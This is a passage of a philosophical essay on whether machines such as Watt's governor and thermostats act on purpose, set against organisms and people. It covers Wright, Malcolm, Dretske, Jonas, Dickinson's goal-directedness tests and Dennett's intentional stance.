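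A defender of Davidson would ask what makes Sehon's claims about what a person would have done in other circumstances true. If Schueler would have stayed in his office had his friend been away, the natural explanation is that his desire to see his friend caused him to leave. Sehon instead takes facts about goals as basic. He accepts that physical science cannot explain why everyday psychology works so well, and admits that a theory that could explain this would be better, other things being equal.

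### Behaviour that occurs because of what it tends to bring about

Larry Wright, who used plankton to distinguish goals from functions, looked for a middle way between these views. On the analysis he developed in the 1970s, a system does something, *B*, for the sake of a goal, *G*, if it meets two conditions:

- *B* tends to bring about *G*.
- *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The explanation is causal in a broad sense, because it concerns how the behaviour came about. It is also teleological, because it cites the behaviour's tendency to produce a certain result. The behaviour can have this tendency before the result occurs, and even if it never does, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. For example, a fox can be chasing a rabbit for food even if the rabbit escapes.

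The governor meets the condition about tendency, since narrowing the valve when an engine races tends to restore its speed. It is less clear whether the valve narrows *because* of this tendency. Suppose a mechanic refits the valve back to front, so that the movement that used to close it now opens it. When the engine speeds up, the balls rise, the valve opens wider and the engine runs faster still, yet the governor keeps moving its linkage just as it did before. If the helmsman's steering cables were crossed, he would also turn the wrong way at first, but he would soon notice and turn the other way.

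However, we can also ask why the engine has this linkage. Watt and other builders connected the balls to the valve because doing so steadies an engine. On this reading, the valve narrows because narrowing tends to steady the engine, but this explanation depends entirely on what the builders knew and wanted.

The narrower reading does not separate minds from machines, because an engineer could build a controller that tries moving the valve in both directions and keeps to whichever one reduces the error. If a mechanic reversed the valve, the controller would correct itself as the helmsman does. On this reading, Wright's analysis usefully distinguishes systems whose behaviour depends on its effects from those whose responses are fixed, but it does not settle which of them act on purpose.

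Butterfill describes Ruth Millikan's similar approach to the reasons for human actions. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. His reason for choosing them might be that she likes lilies, or that she appreciates being given flowers of any kind. Most philosophers would say this depends on which belief he acts on. On a simplified version of Millikan's view, it depends on the history of such gifts. If Ashwin buys lilies now because earlier gifts of lilies succeeded, and they succeeded because the recipients liked lilies, then Sarah's liking lilies is his reason. This is an alternative to Davidson's way of identifying the reason someone acts on. But it starts from Ashwin's intention to cheer Sarah up, so it does not explain what would give a governor an intention.

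### Whether a complete neural explanation excludes purposes

Wright's analysis allows a movement to have both a mechanical explanation and an explanation by its purpose. Malcolm argued that it cannot have both. He imagined a theory of the nervous system that explains and predicts every bodily movement except those that outside forces produce, so that the body is as complete a causal system as a petrol engine. He called the view that such a theory is true "mechanism". His example is a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof and he wants it back. The argument runs roughly as follows:

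1. If mechanism is true, the man's neural states are enough to cause his movements up the ladder, and the theory that explains these movements does not mention intentions.
2. So he would have moved in exactly the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat.
3. One thing causes another only if the other would not have happened without it.
4. So his intention did not cause his movements, and wanting his hat does not explain them. The same goes for everyone's movements.
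5. It is true by definition that someone who wants his hat, and believes that he must climb a ladder to get it, will climb one unless there is some countervailing factor, such as a fear of heights.
6. No discovery about the brain could make this principle false. So if it never explains what people do, either nobody has the relevant wants and beliefs or some countervailing factor is always present.
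7. It is not credible that such a factor is always present. So if mechanism is true, nobody has wants, beliefs or intentions.

Malcolm further concluded that if mechanism is true, nobody can state that it is, because stating something is an intentional act. He accepted that mechanism might still be true, even though nobody could assert it consistently.

Malcolm also used the principle in step 5 to reject a natural compromise, on which neural laws are more basic than explanations by purpose but do not compete with them. He argued that a truth about meaning cannot depend on a law of nature that might have been different. He was right, but this does not rule out the compromise. Bachelors are unmarried by definition, yet whether a particular man is a bachelor depends on ordinary facts. Similarly, whether the man on the ladder wants his hat may depend on his brain, even if the principle about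 wanting does not.

Most of the replies Malcolm considered are objections to step 2. An identity theorist holds that the man's intention is the neural condition that causes his movements, so he would not have moved without the intention. Malcolm answered that it makes no sense to look for an intention's location in the brain. He also saw little hope of explaining how having an intention and being in a neural condition could be the same property.

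Epiphenomenalists, who think that the brain causes intentions but intentions cause no behaviour, can also reject step 2. If one neural condition causes both the intention and the climb, then without the intention that condition would have been absent, and so would the climb. Malcolm objected that the same condition might then have caused the climb together with an intention *not* to climb. In that case people could always do the opposite of what they intended, which he thought absurd.

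A logical behaviourist would say that a man's intention to climb a ladder just consists in his behaviour, including the climb itself. Malcolm replied that a man may intend to climb and then stop because it occurs to him that he will look ridiculous. A behavioural definition of the intention would have to list all such exceptions, and many of them involve further beliefs and desires.

Alvin Goldman gave a simpler reply in 1969. He accepted that an intention can normally cause a movement only if it is necessary for that movement, but he denied that sufficient neural causes make the intention unnecessary. The steam engine shows why he was right. An account of every atom's motion could explain why the valve narrowed without mentioning engine speed. That does not mean the valve would have narrowed even if the engine had not sped up, because the atoms would then have moved differently. Similarly,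 if the man could not have been in exactly that neural state, in those surroundings, without intending to get his hat, then had he lacked the intention in those surroundings, his neural state would have been different. This argument does not require the intention and the neural state to be identical. It does not prove that the intention causes anything, but it removes Malcolm's reason for denying that it does.

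Malcolm also compares the brain to a hidden device. A man turns a doorknob and the door opens, but only because a concealed electrical mechanism happens to open it at that moment, so the man has not opened the door. Malcolm asks whether the man has really moved his hand if neural causes fully explain its motion. But the cases differ in an important way, because the electrical mechanism would have opened the door whatever the man did, whereas the events in his brain would presumably have been different if he had decided to leave the door shut.

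In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he was not entirely convinced by his own position and had not really proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible. *Malcolm's Argument* extends his reasoning to machines. On this view, no machine acts autonomously, because all machine behaviour has an equivalent of a neural explanation. If this argument worked, it would show that the governor does not act autonomously. But it would show the same of the worker at the steam valve, provided that his brain is as complete a causal system as Malcolm imagined. A complete mechanical explanation therefore cannot distinguish the worker from the governor.

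### What triggered the movement and what set it up

Even if intentions are causes, what they are about might make no difference to what they cause. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, quotes Fred Dretske's comparison with a brick that breaks a window. The brick may come from Hoboken, but that has nothing to do with why the window broke. Something in the brain of the man on the ladder may be about his hat, but the fact that it is about his hat may be just as irrelevant to why his legs move.

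Dretske answers by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off a process, while a structuring cause arranges things so that the trigger has the effect it does. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

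Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of the thermostat in his house, which turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature triggers this but does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. To explain that, we have to mention whoever connected the thermostat to the heater.

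For Dretske, behaviour is a process in which an inner state, *C*, causes a movement, *M*. Physiologists can explain what triggers *C* and how it produces *M*. Reasons explain why *C* causes *M* and not something else. The two explanations do not compete, because they explain different things. Lalor illustrates the difference with two women, one running from a charging rhino and the other running the 100 metres at the Olympics. Their legs might move in the same way, but different histories explain why they are running.

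To give reasons this role, Dretske needs to explain how an inner state comes to be about something. He begins with natural signs. A state indicates that something is so if, given certain background conditions, the state occurs only when it is so. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever only when a light is on, and has an inner state that indicates that the light is on. After enough trials, this state comes to cause pressing because it indicates the light. Pressing in response to a state that occurred at random would not have led so reliably to food.

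Once learning has given the state this role, Dretske counts indicating the light as its function. The state can fail to perform that function, so it can now misrepresent. If something else sets it off in the dark, the rat will press the lever as though the light were on. Dretske treats the rat's desire for food similarly, as the tendency to form such links when a movement leads to food.

The metal strip in a thermostat also indicates the temperature, but it is connected to the heater because the installer knew this and wanted a warm house. The same is true of a governor's arms, which indicate the speed of the engine. Nobody had to choose the connection in the rat. Its inner state came to control its movements through the rat's own experience, partly because of what that state indicated.

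One of Ludwig's objections is that people who ask for someone's reasons are not usually asking about his distant past. If we became convinced that a man had existed for exactly five minutes, we would still say that he opened the window because he wanted fresh air. The intuition is persuasive, though Dretske could reply that a man with no history has no reasons yet and only appears to have them.

Another objection is that, on Dretske's account, a state represents the light only after it has come to cause pressing, so its representing the light cannot explain how it came to cause pressing. Only its earlier indication of the light can explain that. Ludwig seems right about this, and it is a problem for the claim that the content of a belief explains behaviour. It is less of a problem for the contrast between the rat and the thermostat, because the earlier indication still shaped the rat's behaviour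 without an installer.

The most serious difficulty is that a belief does not by itself lead to any particular movement. Ludwig points out that someone who believes that you have insulted him may do nothing, insult you back, hit you or start plotting your downfall, depending on what else he believes and wants. Similarly, the man with the hat may never have fetched anything from a roof before, in which case no earlier reward can have tied his belief about the hat to climbing a ladder. Dretske could say that learning gives a belief a more general role, so that its effects depend on the person's other states. But Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could produce such a role, and it is hard to see how it would. Reinforcement might well explain the behaviour of the rat at its lever, or of the controller that learns by trial and error which way to move its valve, but the man on the ladder has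 worked out what to do from what he believes about hats, roofs and ladders.

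## Why a governor is not ordinarily said to act intentionally

The man on the ladder works out what to do from what he believes and wants, and nothing like this seems to happen in a governor. It is harder to say exactly what the governor lacks. Bedau would ask whether a steady speed is good for anything, and Dretske would ask whether the governor learned to respond as it does. Others would say that crediting it with aims does not help anyone predict what it will do. The difference may instead lie in the governor's relation to its supposed end. Perhaps no particular speed counts as its target, or nothing in the governor represents that speed. Or perhaps the target belongs to the governor's owner, or the governor lacks intention because it cannot give the target up.

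### No fixed speed to return to

If a governor has a goal, it is presumably to keep the engine running at the right speed. A small model shows how hard it is to find that speed in the machine. Suppose the linkage admits enough steam to give the engine

power = 50 − 5(speed − 100),

with speed in revolutions per minute and power in any convenient unit. The engine runs steadily when its power equals its load. With a load of 50, it settles at a speed of 100. If a weaver connects another loom and the load rises to 60, the engine slows until the governor has let in enough steam for a power of 60, which happens at a speed of 98. It then stays at 98 for as long as the extra loom is running. It cannot go back to 100, because at that speed the valve would supply a power of only 50.

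The formulas 50 − 5(speed − 100), 60 − 5(speed − 98) and 550 − 5 × speed all describe the same linkage. A mechanic who measured the linkage could discover that each extra revolution per minute cuts the power by 5, but not that 100 is the desired speed. The governor seems to have missed its target by two revolutions per minute only because we used the first formula, which contains 100 because we started with a load of 50. A more sensitive linkage would make the drop in speed smaller without removing it. If each extra revolution per minute cut the power by 50, for example, the engine would settle at 99.8 with the extra loom.

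Engineers' equations for real governors often include a symbol for the "desired" speed. Weinberger follows the algebra in one textbook and finds that this symbol would need a different value for each load. He concludes that it is only a placeholder for whatever speed the engine settles at, and does not refer to any particular speed.

His own causal model treats the engine's moment-to-moment behaviour separately from its behaviour once it has settled. From moment to moment, the load and the steam together determine whether the engine speeds up or slows down. The speed moves the arms, and the arms move the valve. Once the speed has stopped changing, the power must equal the load, so the load determines how much steam the engine gets, and the steam determines the angle of the arms and the speed. We solved the small model in the same order, going from a load of 60 to a power of 60 and then to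 a speed of 98.

Weinberger compares this with a bath with its tap running and its plug out. The water rises or falls until as much flows out as flows in. Widening the drain increases the outflow for a while, but the water level then drops until the outflow matches the tap again. In the long run, only the tap determines the outflow. In the same way, a governor matches the supply of steam to the demand for it. If someone forced the engine to turn at exactly 100, the arms would stop moving and the steam would no longer follow the load. The governor therefore depends on changes in speed to work, even though they look like failures.

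Weinberger does not deny that keeping the speed within a narrow range is useful. But we can describe the governor as holding a speed or as matching a supply, and nothing in the linkage makes one of these its goal.

Other controllers do return to the same speed. Suppose we add a running total to the formula:

power = 50 − 5(speed − 100) + total.

Every second, the total grows by the amount the speed is below 100, or shrinks by the amount it is above. When the load rises to 60, the engine slows as before, but the total keeps growing while the speed is under 100. The engine can settle only when the speed is back at 100 and the total has reached 10. Rewriting this formula doesn't get rid of the 100, because the engine settles there whatever the load. Weinberger argues that controllers that add up past errors, such as a car's cruise control, must somehow keep track of their set point internally,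 whereas Watt's governor need not.

This is a real difference between machines, but it does little to explain why people deny that the governor acts intentionally. In 1846 Werner and William Siemens devised engine governors that corrected for accumulated error, and nobody would say that fitting one makes an engine act on purpose. Living things do not always have fixed targets either. A person's blood pressure and temperature differ between waking and sleeping, and insulin can rise before a meal begins. Some physiologists therefore think the body adjusts such quantities to meet the demands it is likely to face, a process they call allostasis.

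If the governor's goal were whatever speed the engine settles at, the governor could never fail. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, raise this problem for any theory on which a goal is simply an "attractor", a state towards which a system tends. On such a theory, any state in which a system ended up would count as its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. The same problem arises for a marble. A steady breeze makes it settle slightly to one side of the bowl, just as a heavier load makes the engine settle at a lower speed, and neither result is an error.

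### What the angle of the arms stands for

A system might have a target without containing anything that is about the target or anything else. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that Watt's governor works without representations, meaning inner states that the system uses to stand for something. He hoped to show that thinking might work without them too. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. Watt's governor goes through none of these steps, which would require inner states that stand for speeds and pressures.

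Van Gelder thought it was misleading to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, partly because standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that these explanations use the idea without using the word. The engine works by steam pressure, the arms by centrifugal force and the valve by mechanical linkage. The engine's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle, which the linkage can use. Someone who did not realise that the angle registers the speed would not understand why the device works.

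Van Gelder also objected that a correlation between two things does not make one a representation of the other. Bechtel agrees, so he also requires that something use the representation. On his account, the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed because the valve mechanism uses the angle, and uses it because it carries information about the speed.

Van Gelder doubted that the position of the governor's arms even properly correlates with the engine's speed, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel answers that representations can be inaccurate. He borrows Millikan's example of an instrument for detecting radiation leaks that has only ever given false alarms, because there has never been a leak. Its alarms still stand for leaks because of how people use them.

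Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the speed and the angle continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why a thing cannot represent something it also affects. He seems to be right. A helmsman's awareness of his heading guides how he turns the wheel, which changes the heading, and the new heading changes what he is aware of. If mutual influence ruled out representation, the helmsman could not represent his heading either.

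Bechtel calls the angle a very low-level representation. He suggests that van Gelder's real target may be higher-level representations, such as concepts and diagrams, which people may need for long-range planning, when they are thinking about things that are absent. The angle cannot stand for a speed that the engine will reach tomorrow. An opponent can also ask what calling the angle a representation adds when we can already predict from the equations how the arms and the valve will move.

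Even if Bechtel is right about this, he has not shown that the governor represents its goal. The angle stands for the engine's actual speed, not the speed it is supposed to have. A helmsman, by contrast, needs to be aware of both his actual heading and his intended heading to correct his course.

Okasha thinks that representing the goal may be what goal-directed processes have in common. A system can pursue a goal by representing it internally, comparing this representation with its actual state and changing that state to match. He says some animal behaviour works this way, though not all. The representation need not be conscious, but conscious aims are one kind of inner representation, so the proposal easily explains why deliberate human action counts as goal-directed. It also allows for goals that a system never reaches. For example, a salmon can still represent its home stream after the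 stream has dried up.

The proposal is less convincing for processes like a tadpole's growth into a frog. Okasha notes that the tadpole's genes would presumably have to represent the adult frog, which is more controversial than saying that an animal's brain represents the world. If goal-directed processes share no such inner state, he would conclude that they do not form a natural kind, meaning a real grouping in nature.

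On this proposal, Watt's governor has no goal because nothing in it stands for a desired speed. Thermostats are harder for the proposal to explain, since people do not ordinarily say that they act intentionally either. When someone turns the dial to 20 degrees, its position causes the switch to open at about 20 degrees. By Bechtel's standard, that position seems to stand for the desired temperature, with the switch as its user. So if representing the end is what matters, the position of a dial must not be enough to represent it.

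### An end that belongs to someone else

We would naturally say that the dial shows what the householder wants. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who criticised cybernetics in the 1950s, made a similar point about a ship. As Nahas recounts, Jonas thought that when a pilot steers with the help of mechanical sensors and motors, the purpose clearly lies in the pilot, who does not merge with the ship "into one purposive whole". If a self-correcting mechanism replaced the pilot, the purpose would, on the cybernetic account, lie in the sensor, the motor and the connection between them, and so in the ship as a whole. Jonas thought it made no more sense to attribute the purpose to the whole ship in this case than when a pilot steers it.

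Jonas also argued that a pilot keeps a steady course only as a means to something else, such as reaching a port. If the pilot is just following orders, a feedback description fits him better, but it leaves out the purpose of whoever gave the orders. Jonas thought that this chain of explanation could end only with "the ends by which we live". On his view, a governor serves a purpose but has no purpose of its own.

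Mayr similarly said that the naval officer, not the torpedo, determines the torpedo's target. Nahas points out that this creates a difficulty for Mayr's program view. A designer makes a program for a purpose. If the torpedo's goal belongs to the officer, the organism's goal should belong to whatever produced its program, which for Mayr was natural selection. Mayr could reply that natural selection does not want anything, so there is no one else for the goal to belong to, but it does not follow that the goal belongs to the organism.

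A person can also adopt an end that came from someone else. The worker at the steam valve may care nothing about cloth and close the valve only because the foreman told him to, but he still closes it on purpose. The source of an end therefore can't determine whether an action is intentional. The worker has made the foreman's end his own, perhaps because he wants his wages, and the question is what it would take for a machine to do that.

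Jonas's answer was that a living thing has its own existence at stake. An organism dies if it stops taking in and using material from its surroundings, so its survival is a goal that nobody gave it. A governor, like a stone, continues to exist without doing anything. Its iron arms will last just as long if the engine runs out of control, and perhaps longer if nobody starts the engine.

This also gives Jonas an account of failure. A patient with purpose tremor who spills a glass of water has failed by his own standard, because he wanted to drink, whereas a worn governor that makes an engine speed up and slow down has failed only by its owner's standard. Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and historian of medicine, added that a sick person looks for new ways to cope with an illness, which in control terms means that an organism can change its set points as well as return to them.

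Jonas held that we recognise purpose in other living things because we know it from our own experience, and that an outside observer could not discover it by studying metabolism alone. He admitted that this appeal to our own experience was "scientific high treason". It is a weakness if we want to know about machines, because we can't compare our experience with a governor's, or even find out by such a comparison that a governor has none.

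Barandiaran and Rama try to ground goals in self-maintenance without relying on experience. On their view, the function of a heart is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on this pumping and the heart depends on the rest of the body. They think behaviour can have a similar organisation. A habit keeps itself going because it becomes stronger the more often someone follows it. They compare a single habit to a parasite rather than a subject. But when many habits depend on one another, they form an identity that the person's further behaviour can support or undermine.

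Particular goals then matter because of their place in this larger organisation. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. There is none in the refrigerator or the pantry, and the nearby shop has run out of the right brand, but a café has some. After each failure the person tries another way to get it, and getting it serves other goals, such as feeling at ease with friends. By contrast, when a machine fails at a goal that its designers attributed to it, the failure typically has no consequences for the machine.

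One objection to theories that ground purpose in self-maintenance is that people often pursue ends that endanger them. A hunger striker acts on purpose, though survival is not her goal. Barandiaran and Rama think behaviour maintains a way of behaving as well as a body, so they can reply that someone may starve herself to remain the person she is. But almost anything a person does could count as maintaining some identity. If she abandoned her principles and ate, we could say she was maintaining a different one. Nahas, who is sympathetic to Jonas, has a related worry that these theories concentrate on how purpose could exist physically and so take a narrow view of what purposes explain. He prefers to say that organisms pursue a way of life.

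It is also unclear how much self-maintenance is enough. Suppose a governed engine pumps water out of the mine that supplies its coal. If the governor fails, the mine floods, the coal runs out and the engine stops. The engine now depends on its own regulation, but it would be odd to say that steady running had become its own goal. A defender of Jonas could reply that an organism makes and repairs its parts, whereas the engine does not. This is a good reply for present engines, but it implies that adding an automatic repair shop would bring the engine closer to having a purpose, which may well be true if purposes come in degrees.

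A more important limitation is that self-maintenance is very common. Bacteria and plants maintain themselves, but few people would say that a bacterium swims towards food intentionally. If Jonas is right, the bacterium has a goal of its own and the governor does not, but this leaves most of the difference between a bacterium and a helmsman unexplained.

### Changing the means and giving up the end

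The person who wanted ginger ale could have settled for iced tea. People often change their minds in this way, which Okasha notes is awkward for theories that define goals by persistence. When something does not work, people sometimes try another means, but they may also switch to a different goal or give up. A governor, by contrast, keeps adjusting the valve in the same way whether or not this steadies the engine, and whether or not anyone still wants the engine steady.

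The psychologist Anthony Dickinson used two similar abilities to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits in animals. Okasha describes his criteria as follows:

- **The goal criterion.** Whether the animal performs the action must depend on whether the outcome is currently a goal for it.
- **The instrumental criterion.** The action must be sensitive to the causal relationship between the action and the reward.

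To test whether behaviour meets the goal criterion, experimenters first teach a rat to press a lever for food. They use conditioning to make the food less attractive, then give the rat the lever again. If the rat presses as much as before, Dickinson counts the pressing as a habit. If it presses less, this suggests it had been pressing to get the food. The test is most informative if the rat gets no food during it. Otherwise the rat might stop only because pressing now has an unpleasant result, which would not show that it had any particular outcome in mind beforehand.

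To test the instrumental criterion, the experimenter might make the food depend on a different action. The rat must be able to learn that the required action has changed. Dickinson argued that rats meet both criteria, and took meeting the instrumental criterion to show that an animal represents its action as causing the outcome.

Okasha thinks this second criterion is too strict. An animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to reason that if it did one thing, it would get another. He prefers to call behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no explanation without beliefs and desires is feasible. He admits this is vaguer, and it also makes whether behaviour counts as goal-directed depend on how good we are at thinking of other explanations.

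An experiment with human infants supports his doubts about strictness. An adult repeatedly hides a toy in one place, A, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it there each time. The adult then hides the toy in another place, B, while the infant watches. If the infant has to wait a few seconds before searching, it usually reaches for A again. Reaching for A no longer works, but it would be strange to conclude that the infant was not trying to get the toy. Barandiaran and Rama think the infant is pursuing a goal and that its habits of movement are badly coordinated with that goal. They cite evidence that infants do much better on the later trials if they are standing instead of sitting, which is easier to explain if the problem lies partly in a habit of movement.

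Apparent flexibility can mislead observers too. *Portia* spiders will detour round an obstacle to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Before they set off, they seem to scan the ground carefully, as if planning a route. But in experiments that Okasha takes from Louise Barrett's work, the spider used a rule of thumb. At each moment, it chose its direction according to whether there were horizontal lines in its field of vision, and this was enough to take it along the most direct route to the prey.

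These experiments are good evidence that the spider does not plan its detours, but weaker evidence that it has no goal. Someone who finds her way out of a maze by keeping one hand on the wall is also following a simple rule, and she wants to get out. The experiments do show that a single impressive performance is not enough to establish that an animal has a goal. Carolyn Ristau's study of piping plovers provides a better kind of evidence. A plover draws predators away from its young by pretending to have a broken wing, and its display varies closely with where the predator is and how it moves. Ristau argued that only a desire to lead the predator away accounts for this precision. The spider experiments are a reason for caution here too, because a rule that responded to the predator's position might produce some of the same variation.

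Watt's governor fails both of Dickinson's criteria. If the mill closes and nobody needs a steady speed, the governor keeps regulating the engine as long as there is steam. It also cannot learn to compensate if the valve is reversed. A controller that learns by trial and error which way to move its valve arguably meets a simple version of the instrumental criterion.

Engineers can also build systems that seem to give up, such as the many furnace controllers that shut down after several failed attempts to light the burner. Barandiaran and Rama would not count merely stopping, or recording a failure, as abandoning a goal, because they require the system to move on to another goal that makes sense given its wider aims. Similarly, they do not think a robot has succeeded, from its own point of view, just because it halts after finishing a task.

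A thermostat that turns the heating down when the house is empty comes closer to meeting Dickinson's criterion, because it stops pursuing warmth when warmth is no longer useful. But the warmth is useful to the residents, not to the thermostat, and the criterion requires that the outcome is currently a goal *for the animal*. Experimenters can apply it to a rat because they already assume that the rat wants some things and not others. They can use it to find out which actions serve those wants, but not whether a machine has any wants.

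People may not always meet these conditions. A smoker who has tried to quit may be unable to resist a cigarette, but he still lights it on purpose. The conditions probably describe what a system can do in general, not on every occasion. The smoker can use a match if his lighter is empty, and he would drop the cigarette if he noticed a gas leak.

### From a marble to a person

The table compares seven systems. "Arguably" marks an answer that depends on a disputed theory. If a system can miss a target, that target must be something other than the state in which the system happens to settle.

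| System | Has a target it can miss | Has a state that stands for present conditions | Has a state that stands for the end | Has an end of its own | Can learn a new means | Can give up an end that loses its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Watt's governor | No | Arguably | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Arguably | Arguably | No | No | No |
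| Homing torpedo | Yes | Arguably | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Arguably | Arguably | Doubtful | Arguably | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Rat | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The rat's place in the table can be disputed. Davidson argued that a creature without language cannot have beliefs or desires, so the rat could not act on them. At the other extreme, some biologists credit plants with intelligence and single cells with knowledge of their surroundings. Okasha gives little weight to arguments that rule out animals in advance, because other animals share much of our evolutionary history and have similar nervous systems. If inner representations cause much of what people do, the same is probably true of some animals.

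If Bechtel is right, the governor and the rat both have a state that stands for present circumstances, but the other five conditions separate them. Having a target it could miss cannot be what makes the rat's behaviour intentional, because a thermostat has one too. The thermostat may also have a state that stands for its end. Unlike every machine in the table, the rat has an end of its own, but so does a bacterium.

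The abilities to learn new means and to give up an end are the criteria that best fit ordinary judgements, because they group the rat with the person and probably the bacterium with the machines. Yet a controller can learn which way to move a valve, and a thermostat can stop heating an empty house. The rat stops pressing the lever because the food is no longer worth anything to it. To say the same of the thermostat, we would have to show that a warm room had been worth something to it.

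## Treating a system as an agent

We can ask whether it helps to treat a thermostat as though it wanted a warm room, instead of looking inside it for whatever would make a warm room matter to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, thought this was the question to ask about people, animals and machines alike. He called anything whose behaviour we can predict by crediting it with beliefs and desires an "intentional system". "Intentional" has its technical sense here, because beliefs and desires are about things. But the method also bears on acting on purpose, because it predicts what something will do from what it is supposedly trying to achieve.

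### Predicting one machine in three ways

Dennett's example is a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. In principle, the opponent could find out the physical state of every part and use the laws of nature to work out what the machine will do. Dennett calls this the physical stance. A working computer has too many variables for anyone to track, so people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

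An opponent who knows the program can predict the computer's reply by following the instructions, ignoring the electronics. This is the design stance, which assumes that each part works as designed. We take this stance when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken.

Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. Their opponents could still work out the best move, given the rules, the position and the aim of checkmate, and expect the computer to make it. This method, the intentional stance, assumes that the program plays well as well as that the machine is working, so a prediction can fail if either assumption is false. It rarely picks out a single move, but Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers*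 that perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves usually have anything to be said for them, so it rules out most of the possibilities.

We can predict a thermostat's behaviour in the same three ways. A physicist could calculate how far the metal strip will bend as the room cools. A householder who knows what the dial is for can predict that the furnace will start at about 20 degrees. Someone taking the intentional stance would say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder than that, so it will turn on the furnace. All three methods are easy here, and the third adds little to the second.

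The intentional stance is much more useful with animals and people. Dennett's basic rule is to credit a system with the beliefs and desires it ought to have. It ought to believe the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. It ought to want things like food and survival, and whatever it believes is the best means to them. We then predict that it will act rationally on these beliefs and desires. For example, if a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese.

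### The lectern and the thermostat

In 1971 Dennett said that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. He added that he was not claiming such systems really have beliefs and desires. Ten years later he went further and claimed that if a system's behaviour can be predicted "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance, the system is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one.

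This criterion seems to let in far too much. Dennett imagines someone crediting the lectern in his lecture room with the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, as it does. Dennett answers that this prediction gives us nothing new, because we already knew the lectern would not move and chose its belief and desire to fit. By contrast, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and computers will do.

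However, what is practical depends on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict human behaviour by calculating the motion of every particle. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. Yet it would be strange to conclude that, from the Martians' point of view, people have no beliefs.

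Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones an order for 500 shares. They still miss the pattern unless they see that countless other movements, or another broker's, would have had the same effect on the market. In another example, a human being and a Martian hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and ask the caller to pick up some wine on the way home with the boss. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the route, so the human's success looks like magic to it. Dennett concludes that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

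This is a good answer to Nozick, but it undermines the answer about the lectern, which relied on what we happened to know already. A better objection to crediting the lectern with beliefs is that it saves no observer any work. "It wants to stay here and believes that it is here" is no simpler than "it stays here", and it predicts nothing more. Crediting Watt's governor with desires is even worse, because it leads to a wrong prediction. In the small model of a governed engine, someone who thought the governor wanted a speed of 100 would expect the engine to return to 100 after a weaver connected another loom. The engine settles at 98, as anyone who knew how the linkage worked could have calculated.

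The thermostat is a harder case, and Dennett does not draw a line between it and us. Its "belief" is only that something or other is too high or too low, because someone could attach the same control mechanism to a water tank or a train, where it would regulate the water level or the speed. Dennett first suggests that we might grant the thermostat half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but this is too generous because it has no concept of heat or boilers.

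Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. Engineers give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. They let it choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms, until in practice only one interpretation of its inner states fits. Dennett would not say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room until then. He insists that there is no "magic moment" at which a real representation of the world appears, though he accepts that the difference in degree between a thermostat and a person is enormous.

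*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests what the simple thermostat lacks. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. It is not credible that a single physiological mechanism is common to all these cases and absent from the rest of the animal's behaviour. What unites them is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat does not meet this "unity condition" because the bending of one metal strip explains every case in which it turns on the heat. The condition gives the right result here, and it explains why the improved thermostat, which has several ways to detect that a room is cold and several ways to warm it, is a better candidate.

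### Three beliefs and a goal

The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) distinguished between legitimate and useful ascriptions. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

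McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He did not ascribe to it any beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. The thermostat also does not understand the concept "too cold", since those are our words for its belief.

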